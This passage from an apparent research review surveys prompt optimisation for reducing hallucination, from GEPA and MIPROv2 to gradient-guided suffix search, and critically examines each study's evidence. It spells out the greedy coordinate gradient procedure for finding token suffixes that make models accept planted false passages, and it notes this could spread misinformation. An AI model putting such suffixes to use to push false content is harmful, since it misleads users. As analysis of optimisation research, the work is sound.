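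The baseline prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. Two prompts gave fuller instructions. Two others repeated the one or two sentences whose embeddings were closest to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion". The last two repeated randomly chosen sentences instead, as a control. Jaaouine and King compared each summary with the abstract on six measures of similarity: three kinds of ROUGE, METEOR (a similar word-matching score), and two measures based on embeddings. These are the averages over all six:

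| Prompt | Mean similarity to the abstract |
|---|---|
| "Summarise" | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| The same request with five named sections | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repetition significantly increased word overlap, and repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones. Jaaouine and King conclude that prompts can affect hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations or have anyone check the summaries for errors.

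Their measures favour copying. A word-for-word copy of the abstract would get a perfect or nearly perfect score. The models could have produced one, because their limit was 300 tokens, or about 225 words, and seven of the eight abstracts were shorter than that. The request for a concise abstract may have scored worst because it made the models' output shorter.

They also measured how closely the summaries resembled the two key sentences alone, and the results again point to copying. The average similarity was 0.363 with the baseline prompt, 0.411 when the prompt repeated those sentences, and 0.502 when it repeated two other sentences. If repetition worked by drawing attention to the repeated content, repeating the key sentences should have had the larger effect. Longer summaries that copy more of everything would explain the result better. The study is therefore weak evidence that repetition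 reduces hallucination, and no evidence that it does so without making summaries worse.

### Automatic search as a loop

Trying seven prompts by hand is already a small search. To automate it, an operator needs a set of examples, a program that scores outputs, and a language model to propose new wordings. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a typical version:

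1. Write a starting prompt.
2. Run it on the training examples and collect the ones it gets wrong.
3. Show a language model the prompt and these failures, and ask for several revised prompts.
4. Score the revised prompts on separate validation examples and keep the best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, here up to three times.
6. Score the final prompt on test examples that the search has not used.

The researchers used 100 to 300 examples for the search, split equally between training and validation. Methods differ mainly in how they propose new wordings and how they decide which to test.

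**GEPA**, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, learns from written comments on its failures. A score of 0.67 gives a model little help with rewriting a prompt. A comment such as "the summary says the bridge will reopen in May, but the article says March" suggests an instruction to check dates. The method in *GEPA* (2025) works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the starting prompt on every selection example and put it in a pool.
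2. For each selection example, find the prompts in the pool with the highest score. Discard any prompt that another prompt equals or beats on every example and beats on at least one. Draw one of the remaining prompts at random, giving more weight to those that are best on more examples.
3. Run the chosen prompt on a few feedback examples. Record the outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program.
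4. Give this record and the prompt to a language model. Ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better instruction.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise drop it.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

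Step 2 keeps a prompt that is unusually good on a few examples even if its average is poor. One prompt might handle dates well and another quotations, and later rewrites can build on either. If a system contains several prompts, GEPA revises them one at a time and can also combine parts of two candidates. GEPA's Pareto front compares scores on different examples, so it doesn't by itself balance consistency against relevance.

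Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights, by 6% on average. It used up to 35 times fewer rollouts (runs of the system on an example). It also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%. The tasks were general and included competition mathematics, so the gains might not carry over to hallucination.

**MIPROv2**, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes with DSPy, a framework for building programs around language models. The developer specifies the inputs, the outputs and a scoring function, and DSPy writes the prompts. MIPROv2 prepares its candidates first and then searches among them:

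1. Run the program on training examples and save the runs that score well. Group them into several sets of worked examples for the prompt.
2. Give a language model a description of the data and the program, some worked examples and a tip about style. Ask it for a number of instructions, say ten.
3. Choose one instruction and one set of worked examples, and score the combination on a small batch of validation examples.
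4. Use the scores so far to estimate which choices lead to good results, and pick the next combination accordingly.
5. From time to time, score the combination with the best average so far on the whole validation set. At the end, return the best combination from these full tests.

In step 4, the Bayesian part, the optimiser divides past trials into a better group and a worse group, then favours choices that are relatively more common in the better one. Suppose instruction 7 appears in four of the ten best trials and two of the other twenty. Its frequencies are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of 4, so the optimiser will probably try it again with a different set of worked examples. With ten instructions and ten sets of examples, this method can find a good combination without testing all 100. A zero-shot version optimises only the instructions and leaves worked examples out of the prompt.

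To reduce hallucination, the operator could use a consistency checker as the scoring function in either GEPA or MIPROv2. GEPA would benefit more from a checker that also explains each error. MIPROv2 needs only a numerical score, but it can choose only among the instructions that the language model proposed in step 2.

### Gains that disappear on new examples

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how far a winning prompt's score overstates its real quality. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, both rewrote the prompts and performed the tasks, which were classifying questions (TREC) and bank customers' queries (Banking 77).

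When the search started from a good instruction and used 16 validation examples, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking 77. On new examples, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking 77. With 256 validation examples, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking 77, and the gains on new examples were 4.3 and 1.8.

The starting prompt mattered a great deal. The search gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking 77 when it started from a one-sentence prompt. Nearly all of the gain came from the first rewrite, so an operator with a crude prompt may get most of the benefit by asking a model to improve it once.

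Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, used GPT-5 to write prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. On five benchmarks covering law, knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy, they found a smaller gap, with an average gain of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on new ones. They also tracked which answers changed, because the average can rise even when the model gets some questions wrong that it got right with the old prompt. When they gave the optimiser this information, fewer answers changed, but accuracy on new examples did not improve.

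### What the search loses when the score leaves it out

In *UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025*, Qi, Zhu and Liang (2025) used DSPy to improve summaries of answers on medical forums. Each summary had to cover one perspective, such as suggestions or personal experience. They ran the zero-shot version of DSPy's MIPRO optimiser on Llama-3-8B to maximise the average of four relevance metrics: ROUGE-L, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore (which compares the embeddings of words). All four compare a summary with a human reference, so the score did not measure whether the summary was faithful to the original answers.

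The table gives their results on the validation set. The first row is for a detailed prompt they wrote by hand. The first numerical column is the average of the four metrics, calculated from their figures.

| System | Optimised score | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 0.376 | 0.315 | 0.247 |
| With prompt optimisation | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.291 |
| With prompt optimisation and fine-tuning | 0.427 | 0.366 | 0.251 |

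Prompt optimisation raised the scores for both relevance and consistency, but Qi and colleagues calculated the consistency scores, AlignScore and SummaC, by comparing each summary with the reference summary instead of the source. A summary closer to the reference will tend to score better on all these measures, even if its consistency with the forum answers has not changed. They also reported test-set results only for the system with fine-tuning, so the gain from the prompt alone might partly be overfitting.

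Fine-tuning raised the average of the four metrics further but almost eliminated the gain in SummaC. A search that chose between the two systems by this average would have picked the one with the lower SummaC score.

*ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the loss easier to see because it optimises an instruction for one goal and then for another. The paper studies agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. An agent's record of past steps grows until it becomes expensive and distracting, so a second model summarises it. Kang and colleagues optimised the summarising instruction and left the weights of both models unchanged.

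In the first stage, the researchers ran the agent on training tasks with and without summaries and picked out the tasks it completed only without them. A language model compared the full and summarised records of these tasks to work out what information the summaries lacked. It then rewrote the instruction several times, and the researchers kept the version with which the agent completed the most tasks. In the second stage, the language model identified which information the agent had used in tasks completed with summaries, and revised the instruction so that summaries would leave out the rest.

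They tested both versions with GPT-4.1 as agent and summariser. These are the results for summaries of the agent's history:

| Summarising instruction | AppWorld, tasks completed | OfficeBench, accuracy | Eight-question search task, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 56.0% | 76.8% | 36.6% |
| General instruction | 43.5% | 71.6% | 37.6% |
| Optimised for task success | 51.2% | 74.7% | 37.3% |
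| Then optimised for length | 56.5% | 72.6% | 33.5% |

The second stage helped on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps and the records contain a lot of repetitive output. It hurt on the other two tasks. On the search task, the agent's longest context shrank by only 1%, from 4,710 to 4,650 tokens, but exact answers fell by a tenth. Kang and colleagues suggest that heavy compression removes small facts the agent needs for its final answer. They recommend stopping after the first stage when exact facts matter.

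Comparing successful and failed runs is a useful idea for summarisation in general. An operator could look for questions that a reader can answer from the full document but not from the summary, then revise the prompt to recover the missing facts. The optimisation cost less than $2 per benchmark, plus about $20 to run the agent on AppWorld's training tasks. However, Kang and colleagues measured task success and length, so they would not have noticed an invented detail that did not affect the task.

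### Small edits to each user's prompt

All the methods so far look for one instruction to use with every input. *POaaS* (Prompt Optimization as a Service; Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead edits each user's prompt separately, on the theory that typing errors and missing context cause some hallucinations. It is for small models that run on phones and similar devices.

POaaS first uses simple rules to score the prompt for typing errors, completeness, fluency and clarity. If the score is good enough, POaaS passes the prompt on unchanged. Otherwise it can call three specialists. The Cleaner corrects spelling and grammar, the Paraphraser makes the wording clearer, and the Fact-Adder puts up to three short facts in front of the request. Each specialist is a Llama model with a small set of fine-tuned extra weights, but the weights of the model that answers the user do not change.

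A guard model checks each edit and rejects corrections that add information, paraphrases that change the meaning, and facts that lack support or give away the answer. POaaS then measures the new text's drift from the original, using a mix of character and word overlap. On clean prompts, it rejects corrections with a drift above 0.15 and paraphrases with a drift above 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also rejects a final prompt more than 2.4 times as long as the original. If no edit passes, POaaS sends the user's original prompt to the model.

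Shim and colleagues compared POaaS with three search methods. EvoPrompt mutates and recombines prompts, OPRO shows a model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one, and PromptWizard alternates between criticism and rewriting. The same small model had to write the prompts and answer the questions. Task accuracy is the average over three reasoning benchmarks, and the other columns give the share of outputs in which GPT-5, acting as a judge, found no hallucination:

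| Model and method | Task accuracy | HaluEval | HalluLens | FActScore prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, original prompt | 63.7% | 68.2% | 48.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3B, POaaS | 66.0% | 70.2% | 52.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3B, EvoPrompt | 59.8% | 67.6% | 46.8% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3B, OPRO | 57.5% | 66.8% | 45.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3B, PromptWizard | 48.8% | 65.2% | 43.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama 8B, original prompt | 70.1% | 74.6% | 56.2% | 24.8% |
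| Llama 8B, POaaS | 71.5% | 76.0% | 57.6% | 26.2% |
| Llama 8B, EvoPrompt | 66.1% | 74.0% | 54.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 8B, OPRO | 63.5% | 73.0% | 52.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 8B, PromptWizard | 54.9% | 71.4% | 50.2% | 22.6% |

The gains from POaaS are small. Each benchmark had 500 examples, so the 1.4-point gain on the larger model is seven answers. Shim and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The judge checked only for hallucinations, so a vaguer answer could have counted as an improvement.

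The search methods made hallucination worse on both models. They added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to each prompt, compared with an average of 48 for POaaS, and small models often perform poorly with long instructions. These results are evidence against using a small model as its own optimiser, but they don't show what would happen if a stronger model wrote the prompts.

POaaS had a larger effect on damaged prompts. When the researchers deleted 15% of the words, the 3B model's task accuracy fell to 40.2%, and POaaS raised it to 47.6%. With the same damage, POaaS raised the 8B model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.8%. When the researchers instead replaced 15% of the words with unrelated ones, POaaS added 5.8 points for the 3B model and 3.8 for the 8B model. Most of the gain came from the Cleaner, which alone recovered 5.8 of the 7.0 points that the full system gained on the 3B model with 10%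 of the words deleted. These results are all for task accuracy, and Shim and colleagues give no hallucination rates for damaged prompts.

On clean prompts, the Fact-Adder contributed most of the gain in task accuracy. If it also explains the lower hallucination rates, they come from giving the model more information rather than better instructions.

POaaS's published settings are hard to reconcile with its results on clean prompts. It skips a prompt if the overall quality score is above 0.75 and the typing-error score is below 0.20. Quality is one minus the largest of four penalties, and under the published rules the penalties for completeness, fluency and clarity never exceed 0.2. A prompt without typing errors should therefore always go through unchanged. The FActScore prompts are all "Tell me a bio of" plus a name, so POaaS should have left nearly all of them alone. Yet the smaller model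 improved most on these prompts, by 5.4 points. Either the software differs from its description or something other than the edits caused the gain.

POaaS takes about 0.95 seconds per query on the 3B model. The evidence supports correcting spelling when an operator's users type carelessly. There is much weaker evidence that POaaS reduces hallucination on well-written prompts.

### A claimed 25% reduction in hallucination

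Ruksana, Kurra and Baradwaj (2026) report a much larger effect in *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy-Based Declarative Learning*. They claim that DSPy reduced hallucination rates by about 25% overall, by 25% to 30% for GPT-4-Turbo and by 18% to 22% for Llama-3-70B. They list several baselines and six public benchmarks, including HotpotQA for question answering and XSum for summarisation.

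The paper does not support this claim. It gives no hallucination rates before or after optimisation, no number of test examples and no measure of uncertainty. Its only results table covers three customer service questions, such as whether customers are happy with schedules, none of them from the six benchmarks. The table shows improvements of 8.5 to 10.6 points, while the text reports accuracy gains of 32% to 45%.

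Even with full results, the design could not isolate the effect of the prompt, because the DSPy system also checked statements against outside sources and used detectors trained to find unsupported claims. Ruksana and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to these checks. A fair test would use the same retrieval and detectors with both the hand-written and optimised prompts, then compare the outputs on new examples.

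Their proposed objective, αA − βH, is more useful than their evidence. A is accuracy, H is the hallucination rate, and the operator chooses the weights α and β. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, a prompt that lowers accuracy by three points is worthwhile only if it lowers hallucination by more than 1.5 points. They do not state which weights they used.

### Whether larger models gain less

Most studies of prompt optimisation used small or old models. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that need only text access to a model. They used two larger models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were classifying film reviews and news, summarising chat messages, and simplifying sentences. The average relative gain on each task was 0.8% to 1.1% for DeepSeek V3 and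 0.9% to 2.8% for Gemini.

Zhou and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. On film reviews, the gain fell from 12% for the model with 7 billion weights to 5.9% for the one with 72 billion, and was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. The other tasks showed a similar trend. They suggest that small models benefit from hints that larger models don't need, such as being told that a text is a news article.

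None of these tasks measured hallucination. In the summarisation task, the starting prompt was "Please summarize the main context." For every model whose optimised prompt is listed, the search added a request for brevity or for leaving out unnecessary detail. The score was ROUGE-L against reference summaries, which probably rewarded short outputs. Giskard's results suggest that similar requests for brevity can make models less reliable on factual questions, so an operator who optimised for ROUGE could increase hallucination without noticing.

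Larger models may still respond more to an instruction that asks for something new. Weller and colleagues found that the Wikipedia phrase increased quotation in larger models but had no effect on it, or reduced it, in the smallest ones they tested. A large model can already summarise without a carefully worded request, so rewording the request changes little. But without an instruction, it has no indication that the operator wants Wikipedia's account or prefers an abstention to a guess.

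*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found no simple relation between a model's ability and its gain across 141 optimisation runs on eight models that solved chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models, Luna and Muse, and overtook both after optimisation. The researchers suspect that the new prompts made its long-winded reasoning more efficient. The weakest models stayed far behind, despite some significant improvements. Chess puzzles have definite answers and no source text, so operators still have to test on their own documents whether optimisation reduces hallucination in current large models.

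## Searching for suffix tokens

A program with white-box access to a model can build a short suffix by using only a loss to choose each token. The suffix usually looks like nonsense, but a prompt can work without being readable.

### How gradients guide the search

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for such strings with BERT and RoBERTa, early models of 110 and 355 million weights that fill in a blank in a text. To classify film reviews, they put the same few extra tokens between every review and the blank. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with its best tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% with the handwritten phrase "this movie was".

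Trying every possible token would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has two million possible one-token changes. The gradient gives a cheap estimate of which changes are worth testing. Let e(w) be the embedding of token w, xᵢ the token now at position i, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

change in loss from swapping xᵢ for w ≈ (e(w) − e(xᵢ)) · gᵢ

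The term e(xᵢ) · gᵢ is the same for every w, so the program only has to rank tokens by e(w) · gᵢ and shortlist those with the lowest values. Calculating the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the program still has to test the shortlisted tokens.

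AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. Greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers every position at each step. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), this apparently minor change gives much better results for the same amount of computation. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) outlines the same procedure, which usually runs as follows:

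1. Start with a filler string of fixed length, such as the letter x repeated 20 times.
2. Calculate the gradient at every position, and shortlist the k most promising replacements for each.
3. Make B new suffixes. Each one changes a single, randomly chosen position to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model with each new suffix, calculate the exact loss, and keep the suffix with the lowest.
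5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Shin and colleagues also applied their search to factual recall. They searched for one string for each of 41 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and excluded the answers from the tokens the search could use. BERT's first choice was right for 43.3% of test facts with these strings, 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with prompts that earlier researchers had found by mining and paraphrasing. Part of the gain may come from better guessing, since Shin and colleagues observed that when one answer was much more common than the others in the training data, the search often just made that answer more likely.

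Another of their experiments tested something closer to factual consistency. They gave BERT a sentence that stated the fact, and with searched tokens it gave the right answer 90.7% of the time. They then made the sentences false, for example by changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and repeated the search. BERT gave the answer stated in the false sentence only 56.4% of the time. The hand-written prompts did worse, at 69.1% with the true sentences and 28.0% with the false ones. Searched tokens made BERT more consistent with the text, but many of its right answers had evidently come from its training.

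### Making a model follow a document

Larger models have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B answers that Apple develops macOS, even when a passage in its prompt attributes it to the BBC. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, searched for 20-token suffixes that would make a model give the passage's answer. They tested the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and put the suffix between the passage and the question. The model encodes the passage before it reaches the suffix, so the suffix can only affect how the model uses the passage when processing later text.

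Ho and colleagues took their passages from two datasets. BaseFakepedia passages assert a false fact throughout, such as that Paris is in Asia. CUB NQ passages are real web text with one name replaced at its first mention. The passage alone changed the models' answers on 42% to 54% of BaseFakepedia items. The researchers kept only items where the passage alone did not change the answer. They then measured the flip rate, which is the share of these items where a method makes the model give the passage's answer without denying it. The flip rate is therefore zero without any intervention.

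A Claude Opus 5 judge read every answer in full. This mattered because models often mention the planted name while rejecting it. Searching for the name alone would have credited 71% to 98% of the models' answers without a suffix.

The search minimised the average cross-entropy of a target string t with m tokens:

L = −(1/m) × Σ log p(tⱼ | prompt, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The target was the planted answer, followed by a full stop and the marker that ends the model's turn. Each search ran for 100 steps with k = 256 and B = 512, so it tested 51,200 candidates for each passage and question. For Llama's 248 BaseFakepedia items, that comes to about 12.7 million model runs.

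Ho and colleagues compared the suffix with ten hand-written instructions in the same position. Some were plain ("Only use the context to answer"), and others presented the passage as fiction or asked the model to play a role. They also tested two methods that need access to the model while it is answering. Context-aware decoding compares the probabilities of the next token with and without the passage, and favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers calculate, to push it towards the passage. These are the flip rates:

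| Method | BaseFakepedia: Llama | Mistral | Gemma | CUB NQ: Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst instruction | 55.2% | 40.2% | 66.1% | 16.4% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Best instruction | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| 20 random tokens | 29.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| Searched suffix | 100% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.2% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| Context-aware decoding | 11.7% | 18.5% | 5.0% | 28.3% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
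| Activation steering, with a prompt | 96.8% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 47.4% | 51.8% | 46.5% |

The suffix did best in five of the six columns. In the sixth, Gemma on BaseFakepedia, the best instruction succeeded on three more of the 180 items than the suffix, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the search. The comparison with steering is less fair on CUB NQ, because the steering vectors came from BaseFakepedia.

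The choice of instruction made a large difference. Ho and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results, but an operator who writes only one instruction could easily write one closer to the worst. "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth of the ten on Llama and last on Gemma. All ten did better with a request for a one-word answer, because models allowed longer answers often stated the planted fact and then took it back. On Gemma, this request raised one instruction's flip rate from 80.6% to 99.4%.

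The suffix's lead on Mistral is less certain than it appears in the table. The best instruction in the table has a flip rate of 68.9% on that model, but an appendix to the study lists an instruction at 96.1%. In two other tests in the study, the best instruction scored 67% and 75% on Mistral, so the table is probably right. If the appendix is right instead, the suffix leads by only about two points on BaseFakepedia.

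On CUB NQ, part of the suffix's advantage comes from passages that contradict themselves, some of which still contain the true answer further down. One web page begins by calling Lady Macbeth the Thane of Lochaber, but the rest is plainly about Banquo. Llama answered Banquo with the best instruction and Lady Macbeth with the suffix. Lady Macbeth counted as the success, though a careful reader might prefer Banquo. On passages that no longer contained the true answer, the suffix's flip rate on Llama was 88.6% and the best instruction's was 85.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The suffix kept a clear lead on Mistral (96.3% against 48.1%) and Gemma (98.2% against 76.8%).

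The suffixes evidently work mostly by making the model use the passage, rather than by containing the answer themselves. Ho and colleagues tested this by keeping each suffix and changing the BaseFakepedia passage. When they deleted the passage, the models gave the planted answer at most 5% of the time. When they blanked out every mention of the answer, the rate was 12% to 15%, perhaps because the rest of the passage still gave clues. They then replaced the planted answer with a new one, such as Siemens in place of the BBC. Llama gave the new answer 90.3% of the time, Mistral 73.6% and Gemma 59.4%, compared with less than 8% without the suffix.

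### New passages, follow-up questions and later turns

A separate search for every document is too expensive for most uses. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a universal suffix for each model, using the average loss over 20 passages. This search tested 128,000 candidates, or about 2.6 million runs of the model, but the operator has to do it only once. They also tried questions that follow from the planted fact, such as which country the developer of macOS is based in, and asked the original question a second time later in the conversation. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the passage:

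| Test | Addition to the passage | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New passages | Best instruction | 98.5% | 67.1% | 100% |
| New passages | Universal suffix | 96.9% | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Follow-up questions | Best instruction | 55.1% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Follow-up questions | Suffix for the original question | 16.3% | 41.1% | 76.5% |
| Follow-up questions | Suffix for the original and other follow-up questions | 68.4% | 67.4% | 87.8% |
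| Same question again | Instruction | 81.2% | 77.6% | 51.8% |
| Same question again | Suffix for the original question | 17.4% | 87.9% | 32.4% |

The universal suffix worked well on new passages but beat the best instruction only on Mistral. On Llama and Gemma, trying ten instructions by hand and keeping the best would have worked at least as well, without computing gradients.

A suffix optimised for one question often had little effect on related ones. On Llama the search had already reached a very low loss, so more steps would not have helped. The suffix worked better on held-out follow-up questions only when the researchers included other follow-up questions in the loss. With that change, when the passage attributed macOS to the BBC, Gemma gave 1922 as the developer's founding date and the United Kingdom as its country, though the passage contained neither fact.

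When Ho and colleagues repeated the question, Llama usually withdrew its answer, in one case with the words "The initial statement was incorrect". For items that failed in this way, they tried including the second turn in the loss. This raised the second-turn success rate to about 96% on Llama and Gemma, compared with 15% and 40% when they only extended the search on the first turn. An operator would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of conversation the suffix must handle. A plain instruction carries over to later turns somewhat better than the suffix on two of the three models.

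In this study, every conflicting passage is false and the model's original answer is true, so a higher flip rate means answers that are more consistent with the document but less factual. Operators whose documents may contain errors have to decide which matters more. The search can also be misused, for example to make a model repeat misinformation planted in a document.

A suffix should not disrupt correct answers when the document is right. Ho and colleagues tested their universal suffixes on 26 true passages. Llama and Mistral kept their correct answers on all of them, but Gemma kept its answer on only 16 (61.5%). On the other ten, it produced stray fragments, apparently of the suffix, instead of answering. Ho and colleagues attribute this to an unstable string and report that it happened just as often on false passages. That is hard to reconcile with the 90.8% flip rate on new false passages,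 since such failures could then have occurred on at most 9.2% of them. Whatever the cause, testing only difficult cases would have missed the lost correct answers.

The suffix also had little room to help when a passage contained information that was new to the model, because all three models already accepted at least 94% of such passages without it. It is therefore most useful when an operator's documents contradict what the model learned in training, such as when a company's prices have changed. It may do much less to stop a model inventing details when nothing it learned conflicts with the source.

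### Suppressing content while protecting quality

Reducing hallucination in longer outputs means suppressing some content without damaging the rest. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization*, built this trade-off into the loss. Their method, Suffix Optimization, looks for a universal suffix that keeps certain words out of a model's answers. A chatbot for people with eating disorders, for example, might have to avoid the word "fat". The loss has three parts:

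L = L_res + L_qual + L_sem

- L_res, the restriction loss, adds up the log probabilities of all tokens in the restricted terms, and averages the total over positions in the output. It falls as these tokens become less likely.
- L_qual, the quality loss, is −log p(y), where y is the model's original answer without the suffix. It keeps the new output close to text that was presumably fluent.
- L_sem, the semantic loss, is one minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the user's prompt and the new answer. It is meant to keep the answer on the subject.

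The first two parts conflict. Li and colleagues chose prompts that would lead the model to use a restricted term, so the original answer y usually contains the words that L_res penalises. The restriction loss also has no lower limit. Reducing a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 50% to 0.5%, though only the second change would make much difference to the output.

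Li and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights on questions whose natural answers were terms such as "Tesla" or "giant panda". Each search began with the instruction "Please exclude words:" and a list of three, six or nine terms. It ran for at most 20 steps of 100 candidates, and stopped early if quality fell by 0.1. In the table, the restriction rate is the share of answers with no restricted term. GPT-4 rated quality, and both scores run from 0 to 1:

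| Model | Restriction: original prompt | Instruction | Suffix | Quality: original prompt | Instruction | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

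Compared with the instruction it started from, the suffix raised the restriction rate on every model and quality on all but Vicuna. But quality was still 0.18 to 0.32 lower than with the original prompt. Vicuna had the best restriction rate and the worst quality, since gibberish answers are unlikely to contain a restricted term.

Even the successes could be poor answers. Asked which innovative company has its headquarters in Cupertino, California, Llama 3.1 answered Apple when given the instruction, but with the suffix it began a story about an unnamed company in Silicon Valley. This counted as a success, although it didn't answer the question. The quality score combines relevance, repetition and gibberish in one number, so it doesn't show how much of the overall loss in quality came from answers like this one.

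With nine restricted terms on Llama 3.1, the complete loss gave a restriction rate of 0.44 and a quality of 0.34. Removing the quality loss raised restriction to 0.67 but lowered quality to 0.10, while removing the restriction loss lowered restriction to 0.06 and raised quality to 0.51. An operator could adjust the weights of the loss's three parts to choose a point between these extremes, but Li and colleagues left them all at 1.

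Writing a better instruction may help more than searching for suffix tokens. In another test, Li and colleagues used a longer instruction that told the model to check its response and replace any forbidden word with a synonym. On Llama 3.1, this instruction achieved restriction rates of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.50 for three, six and nine terms. In the main experiment, the suffixes found by searching from the short instruction achieved 0.43, 0.45 and 0.44. Searching from the longer instruction raised the first rate to 1.00, left the second unchanged and raised the third to 0.52. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different questions.

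The search took 7 to 30 minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor and needed 27 to 55 gigabytes of memory. Li and colleagues suggest that the method could also help control hallucinations, but did not test this. That would need a different restriction loss, because "Tesla" is restricted whatever the prompt, while whether a name is invented depends on the text being summarised.

### Readable suffixes and transfer to other models

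Most operators would have to find a suffix on an open model and then use it on a commercial one. Many would also want to know what the suffix means before deploying it to customers. One suffix that Ho and colleagues found contains "threads xDoes seven xrespect pect liter", which gives no hint of its purpose. They note that a filter for high-perplexity text could catch such strings, though they did not test one.

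*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for garbled strings that produced nearly the same distribution of outputs as ordinary prompts, as measured by KL divergence. These strings matched the effect of the original prompts more closely than GPT-4's readable reconstructions did. They also worked on other models, including proprietary ones, but replacing random tokens damaged them more than it damaged the originals. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites a study by Rakotonirina and colleagues, who found that the prompts found by search that transfer best between models contain more English words and depend less on word order.

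Limiting the search can make a suffix readable. *RLPrompt* (2022) builds prompts with reinforcement learning, and its fluent version restricts the choice at each position to likely next tokens. The researchers also tested whether prompts learned on one size of GPT-2 worked on others, using a task of rewriting reviews in another style. The learned prompts always beat random ones, but how well they worked depended on both the model they were learned on and the model they were used with. Hand-written prompts did worse than all the learned ones on the smallest models but generally better on the larger ones, so the advantage of searched tokens may shrink as models improve at following instructions.

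Li and colleagues' suffixes transferred unevenly between models. With three restricted terms, a suffix from Llama 3 had a restriction rate of 0.93 on Mistral but only 0.43 on Vicuna. Mistral's own suffix had a rate of 0.67 on Mistral. With six terms, a suffix from Mistral had a rate of only 0.17 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.45 for Llama 3.1's own suffix. The search makes at most 20 replacements to a readable instruction, so some of the transfer may be due to the original wording.

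Li and colleagues also tried their suffixes on Poe, a website that hosts many chatbots. Compared with the plain instruction, the suffixes raised restriction rates by 4 to 17 points on four models, but quality fell on two. They had already used all four models in the search, so the experiment tests a new deployment and provides little evidence about closed models from other companies.

Rewriting the suffix during the search is a more promising idea. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, looked for universal suffixes that make small models answer English prompts in German. After half of the 250 steps, a larger model rewrote the suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continued from there. Here are the results for Gemma 2 2B with GPT-5.5 doing the rewriting. All the prompts were new to the search except those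 in the last two cells of the first row, where Akar reused the 20 training prompts:

| Suffix found on Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 1.1 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rewriting | 73.3% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
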